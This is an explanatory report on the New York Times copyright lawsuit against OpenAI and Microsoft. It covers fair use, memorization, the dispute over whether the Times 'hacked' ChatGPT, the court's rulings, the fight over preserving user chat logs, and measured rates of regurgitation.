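# OpenAI's Public Response and Legal Defense in the New York Times Lawsuit

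## The lawsuit and OpenAI's January 2024 reply

*The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation* is a copyright lawsuit over the text that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, used to build its language models. The Times filed it against OpenAI and its largest investor, Microsoft, on December 27, 2023, in the federal district court for the Southern District of New York. Bergen (2023), in *New York Times sues OpenAI and Microsoft for training their AI*, describes it as the first suit by a major media organization over OpenAI's scraping of the web. OpenAI responded publicly in a blog post on January 8, 2024, and in court seven weeks later. Its central position is still that training a model on publicly available text is fair use, the rule in US copyright law that permits some copying without permission. In autumn 2026 the parties were arguing that question before Judge Sidney Stein.

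### What the Times alleged

The New York Times' *Complaint* (2023) alleges that OpenAI copied millions of Times articles, without permission or payment, to train its models. It also alleges that ChatGPT and Microsoft's Bing Chat can reproduce those articles word for word, summarize them closely and imitate their style, giving readers less reason to visit the paper. The Times says this costs it subscriptions, advertising, licensing fees and the commissions that Wirecutter, its product-review site, earns on sales. Exhibit J, an attachment of more than 100 pages, gives examples of GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, reproducing Times articles.

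The Times said it was owed "billions of dollars" but did not name an exact sum. It also asked for a permanent injunction and for the destruction of all GPT and other models and training sets that incorporate its works. The destruction request would apply to entire models, even if the Times's works made up only a small share of their training data.

OpenAI had disclosed almost nothing about GPT-4's training data, so the Times based its argument on the data used for earlier models. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on WebText, a collection of pages linked from Reddit, in which nytimes.com ranked fifth among all sites, with 333,160 entries. By the Times's count, it ranked third in a filtered 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, behind Wikipedia and a database of US patents.

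### How a model memorizes text

A language model predicts the next word in a text. During pretraining, the first stage of building one, software runs the model over a very large collection of documents, compares each prediction with the actual next word, and adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that hold what it has learned) to make that word slightly more likely. Across billions of different passages, most of these adjustments reinforce what the passages have in common, such as grammar, widely reported facts and habits of style.

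When a passage appears many times in the training data, each repetition pushes the parameters toward the same sequence of words. After enough repetitions, the model assigns each next word of the passage such a high probability that the opening alone is enough to make it produce the rest. Retaining the passage is called memorization, and reproducing it nearly word for word is called regurgitation. In its motion to dismiss of February 26, 2024, OpenAI (2024) compared this to an American who hears "I pledge allegiance" and continues by reflex. The two companies largely agree on the science, and both cite the same 2021 paper by Gerrit van den Burg and Christopher Williams. The Times concludes from it that the parameters contain retrievable copies of its articles, while OpenAI treats memorization as a failure to generalize.

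Training data may repeat an article because a crawler collects copies from many websites, or because the developer chooses to run the same documents through training more than once. The difference matters for who is responsible. The New York Times reproduces OpenAI's table for GPT-3, in which documents from WebText2, the successor to WebText, passed through training 2.9 times on average, against less than half a pass for Common Crawl. A popular article can have far more than three copies online, so the two causes probably worked together.

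Some of the complaint's examples come from Browse, the ChatGPT function that searches the web and reads pages to answer a question. They reproduce Times articles from May 2023. The training data for OpenAI's newest model at the time ended in April 2023, so ChatGPT had fetched this text from the web rather than memorized it.

### Fair use, and how a court gets to it

US courts weigh four factors when they decide whether a use is fair:

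1. The purpose and character of the use: whether it is commercial, and whether it is transformative, meaning that it serves a new purpose or adds something new.
2. The nature of the copyrighted work. Factual writing generally gets thinner protection than fiction.
3. The amount of the work that the user copied, and how important that portion was.
4. The effect on the market for the original, or on its value.

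None of these factors settles a case alone. As CJR's *The Times sued OpenAI. OpenAI says that isn’t the whole story* (2024) points out, a commercial use can be fair, and so can copying an entire work. The Times focused its complaint mainly on the first and fourth factors. It argued that copying articles to make a product that substitutes for the newspaper is not transformative.

A ruling's significance depends on the stage of the case. On a motion to dismiss, at the start, the judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a legal claim, so a plaintiff who survives one has not yet proved anything. At summary judgment, after the two sides have exchanged evidence, the judge rules without a trial if that evidence leaves no real dispute about the facts that matter. Fair use depends on evidence about purposes and markets, so judges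 usually decide it at the later stage. OpenAI opened its February 2024 motion to dismiss with a defense of fair use but did not ask the judge to rule on it. OpenAI asked him to dismiss claims over copying more than three years old and three secondary claims.

OpenAI published its January 2024 reply as a blog post, which did not have to meet either standard. No one could yet demand documents supporting its claims.

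### "OpenAI and journalism"

In the post, titled "OpenAI and journalism", OpenAI (2024) made four points, beginning with its partnerships. It had met dozens of news organizations and made agreements with the Associated Press, the German publisher Axel Springer, the American Journalism Project and New York University. The post describes these partnerships as a way to train on "non-publicly available content" and to display current news with attribution. This wording suggests that OpenAI was paying for access or display, while maintaining that it needed no license to use public web pages. A Times spokesperson, however, told Bergen that the law required permission for any commercial use of the newspaper's work.

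OpenAI's second point was that training is fair use. It cited "long-standing and widely accepted precedents" but named none in the text. It listed supporters who had filed comments with the US Copyright Office, and jurisdictions (the European Union, Japan, Singapore and Israel) whose laws permit training on copyrighted material, though foreign statutes do not bind a New York court. The closest American precedents involved Google, which had won cases over thumbnail images and over the scanning of more than twenty million books. CJR judged at the time that the question was untested for AI training. *OpenAI accuses New York Times of ‘not telling the full story’* (Metz, 2024) quotes the Times's lead counsel, Ian Crosby, as replying that the post "concedes that OpenAI used The Times's work". In effect it does, but this does little to weaken OpenAI's position, because fair use is a defense for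 someone who has copied.

Alongside its legal claim, OpenAI said that it gave publishers a simple way to opt out "because it's the right thing to do", and that the Times had used it in August 2023. *New York Times blocks OpenAI from ingesting NYT content* (2023), a post on ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a blog that follows AI copyright suits, reports that the Times changed its terms of service that month to forbid AI training. The Times also blocked OpenAI's crawler in the file that tells crawlers where they may go on its site. These changes could do very little about text already used. The training data for OpenAI's newest model ended four months before the Times made them. Blocking a crawler does not delete an article from a stored dataset or remove its traces from a model's parameters, and OpenAI claimed only that the opt-out stops its tools from accessing a site. The block also does not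 cover copies of Times articles on other websites, which OpenAI says are common. For past copying, the Times could negotiate a payment or sue.

The third point was that regurgitation is a "rare bug" that OpenAI was "working to drive to zero". OpenAI gave no rate. Regurgitation could be rare as a share of all conversations, since few people ask ChatGPT for old news stories, and still be possible for a large share of the articles in the training data. OpenAI seems to have meant that it was rare across conversations. The Times alleged that its examples were a small fraction of what the models had memorized, but it offered no measurement either. Later evidence in the case provided figures. To show that it took the problem seriously, OpenAI cited its withdrawal of a ChatGPT feature in July 2023, after it learned that the feature could reproduce real-time content. OpenAI acted promptly in that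 case, but the fault was in retrieval, not memorization.

### "Not telling the full story"

OpenAI's fourth point was an attack on the Times's account, and it rests on six factual claims with very uneven support.

OpenAI wrote that talks with the Times "had appeared to be progressing constructively" through their last communication, on December 19. The Times agrees that the two negotiated, but says that it made its first approach in April 2023 and that months of talks produced no agreement. Only OpenAI says the talks were going well, and it published no correspondence. Allyn (2023), in *New York Times considers legal action against OpenAI as copyright tensions swirl*, reported on August 16 that the paper's lawyers were exploring a suit, and WPR's *‘New York Times’ sues ChatGPT creator OpenAI, Microsoft, for copyright infringement* describes the talks that month as acrimonious. Relations may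 have improved by December, and the companies may also have been judging progress on different deals. OpenAI describes a negotiation over displaying Times stories in ChatGPT, whereas the Times's side also wanted payment for "the content that's already been used," as quoted in GBH's *New York Times considers legal action against OpenAI as copyright tensions swirl* (2023).

The company also said that it was surprised by the suit and learned of it by reading the Times. This too is the company's assertion, but it is plausible, and Crosby did not dispute it in replying to the post. However, the Times had threatened legal action in August, so by December only the date of the suit could have been much of a surprise.

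OpenAI's more serious claim was that the Times "repeatedly refused to share any examples" of regurgitation, despite OpenAI's promise to investigate. OpenAI produced no letter or email to support this. In its February motion, it said more cautiously that the Times did not allege any attempt to share its results despite being asked. The Times had alleged that it told OpenAI its tools were infringing. In March 2024, it also argued that OpenAI knew ChatGPT would produce protected material, partly because it had been told so, according to Mealey's (2024), in *New York Times*. These statements don't quite answer OpenAI's claim, because the Times could have given notice of infringement without sharing its examples.

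OpenAI's best evidence concerned the age of the articles. It wrote that the examples "appear to be from years-old articles" that had spread to other websites, and it linked to several of those sites. Anyone can check the dates, and OpenAI later calculated that the articles in Exhibit J were between 2.5 and 12 years old when the Times sued. Some of that age is unavoidable, since a model can memorize only what existed when its developer collected the data. The spread to other sites is well documented for a few articles and asserted for the rest. In its motion, OpenAI named several copies, including a *Seattle Times* reprint of a story that the Times had used to test Browse. Such copies help explain why a model memorized an article, but they do not show that OpenAI had permission to use it, and a reprint by one newspaper gives no license to a third company.

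OpenAI inferred that the Times had manipulated its prompts. It wrote that "it seems" the Times did so, often by pasting in lengthy excerpts, and that the models' usual behavior "suggests" the Times either told the model to regurgitate or "cherry-picked their examples from many attempts". This reasoning is fair up to a point, since a hundred examples of something a model rarely does probably took some effort to produce. But OpenAI did not know how much effort, or what settings and hidden instructions the Times had used. Seven weeks later, it went further and accused the Times of hacking. The Times replied that it had prompted GPT-4 with only "the first few words or sentences" of each article, in a brief quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *New York Times replies to OpenAI’s motion to dismiss in testy exchange* (2024). Several sentences can be a fairly long excerpt, so the two descriptions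 partly overlap. The Times's reply does not establish how many attempts failed.

Last, OpenAI said that no single source, including the Times, contributed meaningfully to its models. It published no experiment to test this, such as training a model with and without Times text. WebText2 made up 22% of GPT-3's training mix, though it held less than 4% of the text, and the Times puts its own share of the links in a public re-creation of that dataset at 1.23%. If links are a fair guide to text, the Times supplied about 0.27% of the mix through WebText2 (22% × 1.23%). That share is tiny but large for a single publisher, so the figures partly support each side. The Times reads the weighting as a sign that OpenAI valued its work. OpenAI answered that Times pages were numerous because social media users often linked to them. The argument matters more for the value of a license than for the third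 fair use factor, which concerns how much of each article OpenAI copied, not how much of the dataset the articles filled.

### The same events, retold in 2026

OpenAI maintains a running account of the case, *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*. The November 25, 2026 version omits several claims from January 2024. OpenAI no longer calls regurgitation a "rare bug" or promises to drive it to zero. It also leaves out the December 19 date, the Times's alleged refusal to share examples, the age of the articles and the small weight of any single source. OpenAI, which ended its 2024 reply by hoping for "a constructive partnership" with the Times, now accuses the paper of "looking for an undeserved payday".

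OpenAI has widened its fair use claim. Its January 2024 post defended training, but OpenAI now says that "generative AI training and use" both qualify, which covers what ChatGPT produces as well as how OpenAI built it. The Times has changed the opening of its complaint less. Its *Third Amended Complaint* (2026) still alleges, in the same words as the 2023 complaint, that OpenAI built its models by copying millions of articles.

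OpenAI now tells what remains of its story about 2023 more forcefully. It says the suit came "without warning", a phrase that is absent from the original post and hard to reconcile with the August threats. It also no longer hedges about the prompts, presenting it as a "fact" that the Times went to "elaborate lengths" to "manufacture forced regurgitation". Yet in March 2026 OpenAI was still asking the court to make the plaintiffs hand over the prompts and outputs behind Exhibit J, and to let it question the consultant who worked on the exhibit, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT’s Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026).

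## The claim that the Times hacked ChatGPT, and Judge Stein's 2025 ruling

In January 2024, OpenAI wrote that "it seems" the Times had manipulated its prompts. In its February 26 motion to dismiss, OpenAI told Judge Stein without hedging that "the Times paid someone to hack OpenAI's products" and said this truth would come out in the case. According to OpenAI, this person needed "tens of thousands of attempts" to get the results in Exhibit J, exploited a bug that OpenAI had committed to addressing, and used "deceptive prompts" that violated the terms of use. OpenAI wrote that even with these methods, the person had to feed the model parts of the articles it was supposed to reproduce.

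OpenAI was less certain ten pages later, describing "what appears to have been prolonged and extensive efforts to hack" its models. It cited no evidence for the number of attempts, though it may have counted them, since prompts pass through its systems. If the number is right, the Times rarely succeeded, because 100 examples from 20,000 attempts would be one in 200. That would support OpenAI's earlier suspicion of cherry-picking, but it would not show that anyone broke into a system.

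### Was it hacking?

The Times made Exhibit J by giving GPT-4 the opening words or sentences of 100 articles and recording how it continued them. It did this through OpenAI's API, an interface that lets software developers send text to a model. Developers can set the "temperature", which controls how random the output is, and can add a "system" prompt telling the model how to behave. OpenAI complained that the Times had disclosed neither. Without that information, OpenAI could not tell whether the Times had told the model to act like one of its reporters and reproduce articles verbatim.

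Exhibit J is therefore better evidence of what GPT-4 had memorized than of what ordinary ChatGPT users saw. The complaint contained only two examples of ChatGPT itself reciting memorized articles. In one, the Times asked for the opening paragraphs of a restaurant review, then asked four times for "the next sentence". OpenAI pointed out that ChatGPT had jumped from the second paragraph to the 26th and back to the eighth, and accused the Times of rearranging the passages to make them look continuous. In the other, ChatGPT reproduced 105 words of an article more than 16,000 words long.

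Hacking ordinarily means getting into a computer system without permission, but OpenAI didn't describe the Times doing that. The Times typed text into a service that OpenAI offers to developers. *OpenAI Says New York Times 'Hacked' ChatGPT to Build Copyright Lawsuit* (*Insurance Journal*, 2024) notes that OpenAI did not name the "hired gun" or accuse the newspaper of breaking any anti-hacking law. It came closest in a footnote quoting the Times's ethics handbook, which forbids staff to commit illegal acts.

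OpenAI did allege a breach of its terms of use, which prohibit infringing other people's rights and extracting data. The ban on extracting data fits better, because the Times could hardly infringe its own copyright, and OpenAI argued elsewhere in the same motion that the copyright holder had authorized these outputs. People who test AI models also use "hack" more loosely, for prompts that get around a model's safeguards, and the word would be fairer if the Times had used hidden instructions to do that. The two sides were still fighting over the prompts in 2026. On the public evidence, "extraction" describes what the Times did more accurately than "hacking".

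The Times replied on March 11, 2024, in a brief that called the accusation "as irrelevant as it is false", as quoted by ChatGPT Is Eating the World. It also objected that OpenAI had brought in 19 outside documents that a judge could not consider at that stage. Law360's *NY Times Says OpenAI Is 'Grandstanding' In Dismissal Bid* (2024) quotes the Times's explanation for the accusation, which was that OpenAI's "true grievance" was with what the investigation had exposed, not with how the newspaper conducted it.

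The Times was right that OpenAI's hacking accusation was irrelevant to the motion, because at that stage a judge does not weigh how the plaintiff gathered its examples. Stein did not address the accusation when he ruled. Whether it was false depends on what OpenAI meant by "hacking."

### What OpenAI asked the judge to decide

The motion was partial. OpenAI asked Stein to dismiss the direct infringement claim only for copying more than three years before the suit, and to dismiss entirely the claims of contributory infringement, removal of copyright management information, and unfair competition by misappropriation. It did not challenge the claim over more recent copying, or the Times's claim that ChatGPT damages its trademarks by attributing false information to the paper. OpenAI called fair use the "genuinely important issue" in the lawsuit and said that it would ultimately win on it. But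 it discussed fair use only in the motion's introduction and background, not in the argument section, where a party sets out what it wants the judge to rule on and why.

In its running account of the case, OpenAI now writes that the motion explained how fair use principles "unequivocally applied to training AI models". This fairly describes the motion's opening pages, but OpenAI did not ask the court to rule on fair use in 2024, though a reader could easily think it did. The account no longer uses the word "hack".

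### The ruling, claim by claim

Stein heard argument in January 2025 on this motion and similar ones in two related cases, one brought by the Daily News and seven sister papers and the other by the Center for Investigative Reporting (CIR), the nonprofit that publishes *Mother Jones*. He announced the results in a short order on March 26 and gave his reasons on April 4 in *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation* (2025), an opinion of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York. He dismissed some claims "with prejudice", which is final in his court, and others "without prejudice", which lets the plaintiff try again with better allegations.

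| Claim | Ruling | Plaintiffs affected |
|---|---|---|
| Copying more than three years before suit | Survived | Times, Daily News |
| Contributory infringement | Survived | Times, Daily News, CIR |
| OpenAI's removal of copyright management information | Times claim dismissed without prejudice; the others survived | Times, Daily News, CIR |
| Microsoft's removal of copyright management information | Dismissed without prejudice | Times, Daily News, CIR |
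| Distribution of copies lacking that information | Dismissed without prejudice | Times, Daily News, CIR |
| Unfair competition by misappropriation | Dismissed with prejudice | Times, Daily News |
| Infringement by "abridgment" | Dismissed with prejudice | CIR |
| Trademark dilution | Survived | Daily News |

OpenAI argued that the Times had sued too late over older copying. A copyright owner has three years to sue, but in New York's federal courts that period starts only when the owner discovers the infringement, or should have discovered it with reasonable care. For the Times, the cutoff was December 27, 2020. OpenAI had built the training sets for GPT-2 and GPT-3 before then, and argued that everyone knew they contained Times articles. It cited a November 2020 Times story, which reported that GPT-3 had learned from nearly a trillion words posted across the internet.

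Stein was not persuaded. The story did not mention that OpenAI had copied the Times's own work, and copyright owners, even large and sophisticated publishers, have no general duty to police the internet. OpenAI had a better document in its 2019 notes on GPT-2, which listed the Times among the top 15 sources in the training data, but Stein did not discuss it by name. He required OpenAI to show that the Times knew or should have known about the copying, and left open the possibility that evidence gathered later might show this.

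The plaintiffs claimed contributory infringement as a fallback. If ChatGPT's users, rather than OpenAI, infringed by generating copies of articles, the plaintiffs wanted OpenAI held liable for helping them. OpenAI replied that it had to know about specific infringements, and that the Times had identified none except its own test outputs. Stein applied a looser standard, under which it is enough that a defendant had reason to know of infringement. The plaintiffs alleged widely publicized cases of users extracting copyrighted text, and the Times said it had told OpenAI that OpenAI's tools were infringing.

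Stein held that the 100 pages of examples in Exhibit J, together with the publicized cases, made it plausible that real users were infringing too. He contrasted this with an earlier case in which a legal publisher could name no infringer except its own lawyer. But the Times's side had also produced Exhibit J itself, which weakens the contrast, and much of the inference about real users had to come from the publicized cases.

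The defendants also relied on a 1984 Supreme Court decision that protected Sony's video recorders because people mostly used them lawfully. Stein answered that Sony had no continuing contact with its customers after the sale and had not used other people's films to build its machines. He added that the Supreme Court had never ruled out liability for "material contribution" (knowingly giving substantial help to an infringer), though the Court did rule it out a year later.

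The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) restricts intentionally removing copyright management information, such as a work's author, title and copyright notice, and distributing copies from which someone has removed it. In both cases the defendant must know, or have reason to know, that this will enable or conceal infringement. OpenAI first argued that the plaintiffs had suffered no real injury, since nobody outside the company saw the training data. A different judge, Colleen McMahon, had accepted a similar argument in November 2024, when she dismissed the DMCA claims that the news sites Raw Story and AlterNet had brought against OpenAI. Stein rejected OpenAI's argument. He compared the harm to ordinary copyright infringement, and reasoned that missing notices could hide OpenAI's copying and draw readers away from the publishers.

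The Times lost on a different point, its inference that OpenAI must have stripped out the information during training because the regurgitated passages did not contain it. Those passages were only excerpts from articles, so the author's name and copyright notice could have remained in the training data without appearing in them. The Times also alleged that training removes such information "by design", which Stein found too vague.

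The Daily News and CIR had alleged that OpenAI built WebText with two programs, Dragnet and Newspaper, that extract the main text from a web page. Dragnet discards footers and copyright notices. CIR further alleged that OpenAI chose not to collect authors and titles with Newspaper so that the two programs' output would match. Stein let their removal claims against OpenAI proceed. He dismissed the ones against Microsoft because no plaintiff had alleged that Microsoft removed anything.

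Exhibit J worked against the Times on its distribution claim. Stein held that the law covers complete or nearly complete copies, and found that almost every output in the exhibit broke off mid-sentence. CIR separately argued that OpenAI and Microsoft passed copies to each other. It relied heavily on a remark by Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, that "we have the data", which Stein read as a comment on Microsoft's ability to carry on without OpenAI.

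The Times and the Daily News alleged that OpenAI's exploitation of their reporting was unfair competition under New York law. OpenAI argued that federal copyright law overrides such claims. A narrow exception covers "hot news", where a competitor takes time-sensitive reporting and sells it as its own, but Stein found that it did not apply. Many of the plaintiffs' prompts had named the article they wanted, and those in Exhibit J quoted the articles directly, so ChatGPT was not passing the work off as its own. The plaintiffs also had not alleged that these outputs appeared while the news was fresh.

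Stein rejected the claim over Wirecutter for similar reasons. Its product reviews are not breaking news, and ChatGPT had credited Wirecutter by name. He accepted that OpenAI might be causing the Times real harm here, but held that this was a matter for copyright law.

Only the Center for Investigative Reporting (CIR) alleged that ChatGPT's detailed summaries infringed its copyrights. Stein compared the summaries in CIR's exhibit with the original articles and found that they conveyed the same facts in different words, structure and tone. Copyright does not protect facts, so he dismissed this part of CIR's claim. OpenAI now cites this part of the ruling against all the news plaintiffs, including the Times.

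Four of the Daily News papers sued for trademark dilution, alleging that ChatGPT harmed their names by attaching them to inaccurate writing. OpenAI argued that the names were not famous enough to qualify for federal protection. Stein let the claim continue, citing more than a century of publication, national circulation and many Pulitzer Prizes, including 11 for the New York *Daily News*. He also rejected Microsoft's constitutional challenge to a parallel claim under New York law.

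### Who won in 2025

OPB's *Judge allows New York Times copyright case against OpenAI to go forward* (2025) calls the March order "a victory for the newspaper" and quotes Steven Lieberman, a lawyer for the publishers, welcoming the chance to present the facts to a jury. After the full opinion, the Times and the Daily News said the ruling left the key parts of their cases intact, according to IPWatchdog's *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive*. OpenAI's running account says the court "continued to scrutinize the Times' claims and dismissed a number of them", leaving the case focused mainly on fair use.

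Each description is selective. Stein granted two of OpenAI's four requests against the Times and refused the other two. The Times's central claim survived, but OpenAI had not tried to dismiss it, so its survival is not evidence of its strength. The ruling also did not guarantee a jury trial, since Stein could still decide the case at summary judgment. OpenAI leaves out both of its defeats. The defeat over older copying was probably the most valuable result for the Times, because it kept in the case GPT-2 and GPT-3, the models whose training data OpenAI had described in most detail. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Copyright Claims Advance in OpenAI Lawsuit* (2025) gave a more balanced account on the day of the order, reporting both the claims Stein kept and those he dismissed.

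OpenAI is right that the ruling brought the case closer to a dispute over fair use. OpenAI had stated that aim in its motion, asking Stein to "trim" the complaint and focus on the core issues.

### *Cox v. Sony* and the orders of August 2026

The Supreme Court removed the basis for the contributory claim on March 25, 2026, when it decided *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*, a case about an internet provider whose subscribers had infringed copyright. The Court held that a service provider is liable for its users' infringement only if it intended its service to be used that way. A plaintiff can prove intent by showing that the provider actively encouraged infringement or that the service has no substantial lawful use. Knowing about infringement and continuing to provide the service is not enough. All nine justices agreed on the outcome, but Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued in a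 concurrence for keeping material contribution, according to the American Intellectual Property Law Association, which had taken the same position in the case (AIPLA's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026)).

This went further than OpenAI had asked in 2024, when it argued that contributory liability required actual knowledge of specific infringements. The new test was very hard for the plaintiffs to meet because ChatGPT has many lawful uses and OpenAI's terms forbid infringement.

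OpenAI asked Stein to reject the contributory infringement claim on the basis of *Cox*. The Times instead withdrew it in *The Times's Response to OpenAI's Motion for Judgment on the Pleadings* (2026), filed on June 25. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *New York Times abandons contributory infringement claim v. OpenAI* (2026) treats this as a concession that OpenAI was right about *Cox*, which seems fair. The Times also dropped its trademark dilution claim, saying only that this would save the court's time. It then tried to rebuild part of its case against Microsoft, alleging that Microsoft had encouraged OpenAI's own infringement and supplied OpenAI with services designed for that purpose.

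Stein ruled on August 6. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* reproduces the operative parts of two orders. In the first, he dismissed with prejudice the material-contribution and dilution claims of the Times and the Daily News. He also refused to let them add the new theories against Microsoft, finding no good cause for the change. He denied OpenAI's motion as moot because the plaintiffs had already agreed to what it sought.

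The second order covered Ziff Davis, a digital publisher that had sued separately. Stein dismissed its equivalent claims with prejudice for the models currently at issue. He had put the part of the case about a group of newer models, including o1, o3 and GPT-5, on hold, and he dismissed the claims about those models without prejudice.

OpenAI describes these orders as the court dismissing claims that "continue proving not to hold up under scrutiny". That is misleading about the contributory claim, which had survived Stein's scrutiny in 2025 and failed because the Supreme Court changed the law. It is also misleading about the dilution claims, which the plaintiffs gave up before any court had decided whether ChatGPT's errors damage a newspaper's name. The only contested request by the newspapers that Stein refused in August concerned Microsoft. Still, the practical result favored OpenAI, which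 no longer faced contributory liability for its users' infringement.

### Was the removal of copyright information intentional?

OpenAI continued to dispute the news plaintiffs' DMCA claims in its September motion for summary judgment, *Defendants’ Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), arguing that the claims fail as a matter of law. In its 2024 motion, the company had argued that the statute does not apply if information disappears as the unintended result of an automatic process. That argument would cover names and notices lost, along with menus and footers, when a program extracted an article's text.

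A company can foresee a side effect without wanting it, which is a difficulty for OpenAI. CIR alleged that people in the field knew what Dragnet and Newspaper left out, and that OpenAI's engineers must have known too. If OpenAI also switched off the collection of authors and titles, as CIR alleged, that was a choice rather than a limitation of the software. But CIR itself says OpenAI did this because it wanted consistent data, which is different from wanting to hide infringement. The plaintiffs must prove both that OpenAI removed the information intentionally and that it had reason to know the removal would enable or conceal infringement. If Stein finds that the training was fair use, the second will be much harder to prove, because there would be no infringement in the training itself to conceal.

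## The fight over user chats and how often ChatGPT copies articles

In January 2024, OpenAI called regurgitation rare but gave no rate. The Times's main evidence was Exhibit J, which its own side had produced through the API. OpenAI's output logs, which record what users asked ChatGPT and what it answered, can be used to check how often ChatGPT copies articles in ordinary use and whether people other than testers get it to do so.

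OpenAI keeps chats in searchable tables for about 30 days, then deletes or compresses them. A compressed chat shows little besides details such as its date, so finding every mention of the Times would mean decompressing billions of chats. The two sides therefore agreed to use a sample, but they fought over which chats OpenAI had to keep, how many to sample and who could read them.

### The order to keep deleted chats

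In January 2025, the news plaintiffs asked Ona Wang, the magistrate judge supervising the exchange of evidence, to stop OpenAI from deleting logs. Wang refused to order the company to keep everything, but asked whether it could set aside or anonymize chats that users had deleted. By May, OpenAI had not said whether it would do so without an order, and the plaintiffs had given her figures suggesting that the deletions were extensive. In her *Order* of May 13, Wang (2025) directed OpenAI to "preserve and segregate" all log data it would otherwise delete, even where a user or a privacy law required deletion.

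OpenAI objected publicly on June 5 in *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025). Its chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, called retaining user chats a "sweeping and unnecessary demand" that conflicted with the company's promises to users. It did conflict with them, since OpenAI normally erases a chat within 30 days of a user deleting it. But keeping a chat is different from disclosing it, and the post acknowledged that the Times would not automatically receive the stored data. Judge Stein upheld Wang's order on June 26, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI and NYT Clash Over Millions of Private ChatGPT Conversations*.

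OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted chats ended on September 26 under the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI still had to retain what it had already set aside, except chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. It also had to keep preserving logs from accounts linked to dozens of websites, mostly news sites, that the plaintiffs had named. OpenAI later told users, "We fought that and restored your right to remove them." It did fight the order, but it lost before Stein, and the duty ended through an agreement with the plaintiffs.

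### From 1.4 billion chats to 20 million

In May 2025, the plaintiffs first proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion chats. OpenAI offered 20 million. The plaintiffs asked Wang for 120 million before accepting OpenAI's number, and in August they gave OpenAI a list of the chats they wanted. The sample covered consumer chats from December 2022 to November 2024.

OpenAI then said the agreed sample was a pool in which to search for relevant chats, while the plaintiffs said OpenAI had promised to hand over all of it. In November, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million chats with identifying details removed. When she refused to reconsider in December, she noted that OpenAI had paid to de-identify the entire sample. She wrote that OpenAI had either intended to produce everything and changed its mind or done the work for some other reason, and that neither explanation would "bode well for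 OpenAI".

On November 12, OpenAI appealed to its users again in *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025), which said that the Times was demanding 20 million of their private conversations, supposedly to find people evading its paywall. The post explained that only the Times's outside lawyers and their technical consultants would have access, but it did not mention that OpenAI had proposed the figure of 20 million. In a letter to Wang the same day, which Willison (2025) quotes, OpenAI warned of a "dangerous precedent" and compared the demand to searching the email of tens of millions of Gmail users. The News Plaintiffs (2025) told her that privacy was a "pretext" for withholding evidence.

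OpenAI made a better argument in court. In its December objection, OpenAI (2025) pointed out that removing names does not make a chat about someone's finances or immigration status any less private. It offered to search the sample for text from the plaintiffs' articles and produce only the matches. The plaintiffs had estimated that 0.001% to 0.006% of chats were relevant, which would be 200 to 1,200 in the sample. OpenAI also complained of a double standard, because Wang had refused to make the Times hand over its staff's chats with ChatExplorer, an internal tool that runs on OpenAI's models.

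Stein affirmed Wang's orders on January 5, 2026. National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026) explains that the court considered even chats without copied articles relevant to fair use, since they could show whether ChatGPT competes with the plaintiffs' work. Stein found that the reduced sample, the de-identification and the court's existing limits on the use of evidence protected users enough. He also held that Wang did not have to choose the least burdensome method. OpenAI had relied on a case about secretly recorded phone calls, but Stein found the privacy interest weaker here because users had voluntarily given OpenAI their words.

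This last reason is less convincing as an answer to users' concerns, because people who tell ChatGPT something haven't volunteered it to a newspaper's lawyers. But OpenAI's alternative also had a weakness, because the plaintiffs could have found copying only in chats that matched the search terms, and would have had only summary data about the rest.

OpenAI says it complied. According to the News Plaintiffs (2026), who later asked for sanctions, OpenAI first delivered the sample in December with more than 19 billion redactions. Wang calculated that this was over a thousand per chat and called the data "unusable". OpenAI delivered a more readable version on January 22, a week before the deadline for gathering evidence.

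### The 88 million older chats

On March 9, 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that the logs date from before OpenAI introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT from regurgitating protected books and news articles. They are therefore a better guide to what ChatGPT would produce without the filter.

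The plaintiffs say these chats, in sets of 78 million and 10 million, came from Project Giraffe, OpenAI's internal work on regurgitation. OpenAI had compiled the larger set by June 2023 and had already de-identified it. OpenAI opposed producing them, calling them incomplete and unrepresentative. The chats also contain no Browse data.

### The prompts behind Exhibit J

On March 3, 2026, OpenAI also asked Wang to order the Times to provide the prompts and outputs behind Exhibit J and testimony from the newspaper's consultant, Bloomberg Law reported. This evidence would help test OpenAI's claim that the Times needed tens of thousands of attempts to get those outputs. However, federal rules usually protect a consultant from questioning by the other side if the party that hired them does not plan to call them at trial. It is unclear how Wang ruled.

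OpenAI may already know part of the answer. The News Plaintiffs say it searched its API logs for the Exhibit J examples shortly after the Times sued, but the results are redacted in the public version of their motion. They also say OpenAI has since destroyed virtually all of its API logs. If so, the Times may hold the only full record of its own testing.

OpenAI separately accuses the Times of secretly deleting evidence of its staff's use of OpenAI's models. In its running account of the case, OpenAI says this was "undisputed in court".

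### What the experts measured

The first detailed public figures appeared on September 4, 2026, in OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). All the results below, including those of the plaintiffs' experts, are as OpenAI reports them.

| Whose expert | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Search of 20 million user chats | 24 verbatim cases, or 0.00012% |
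| Times and Daily News | Search of user chats | 0.00011% |
| Ziff Davis | Search of user chats | 0.00002% |
| CIR | Search of user chats | 0.000008% |
| The Intercept | Search of user chats | 0.000002% |
| OpenAI | Over 68,000 outputs from prompts about 710 random articles | No cases |
| OpenAI | Over 9,400 adversarial prompts aimed at 19 random articles | 2.3% of the text on average |
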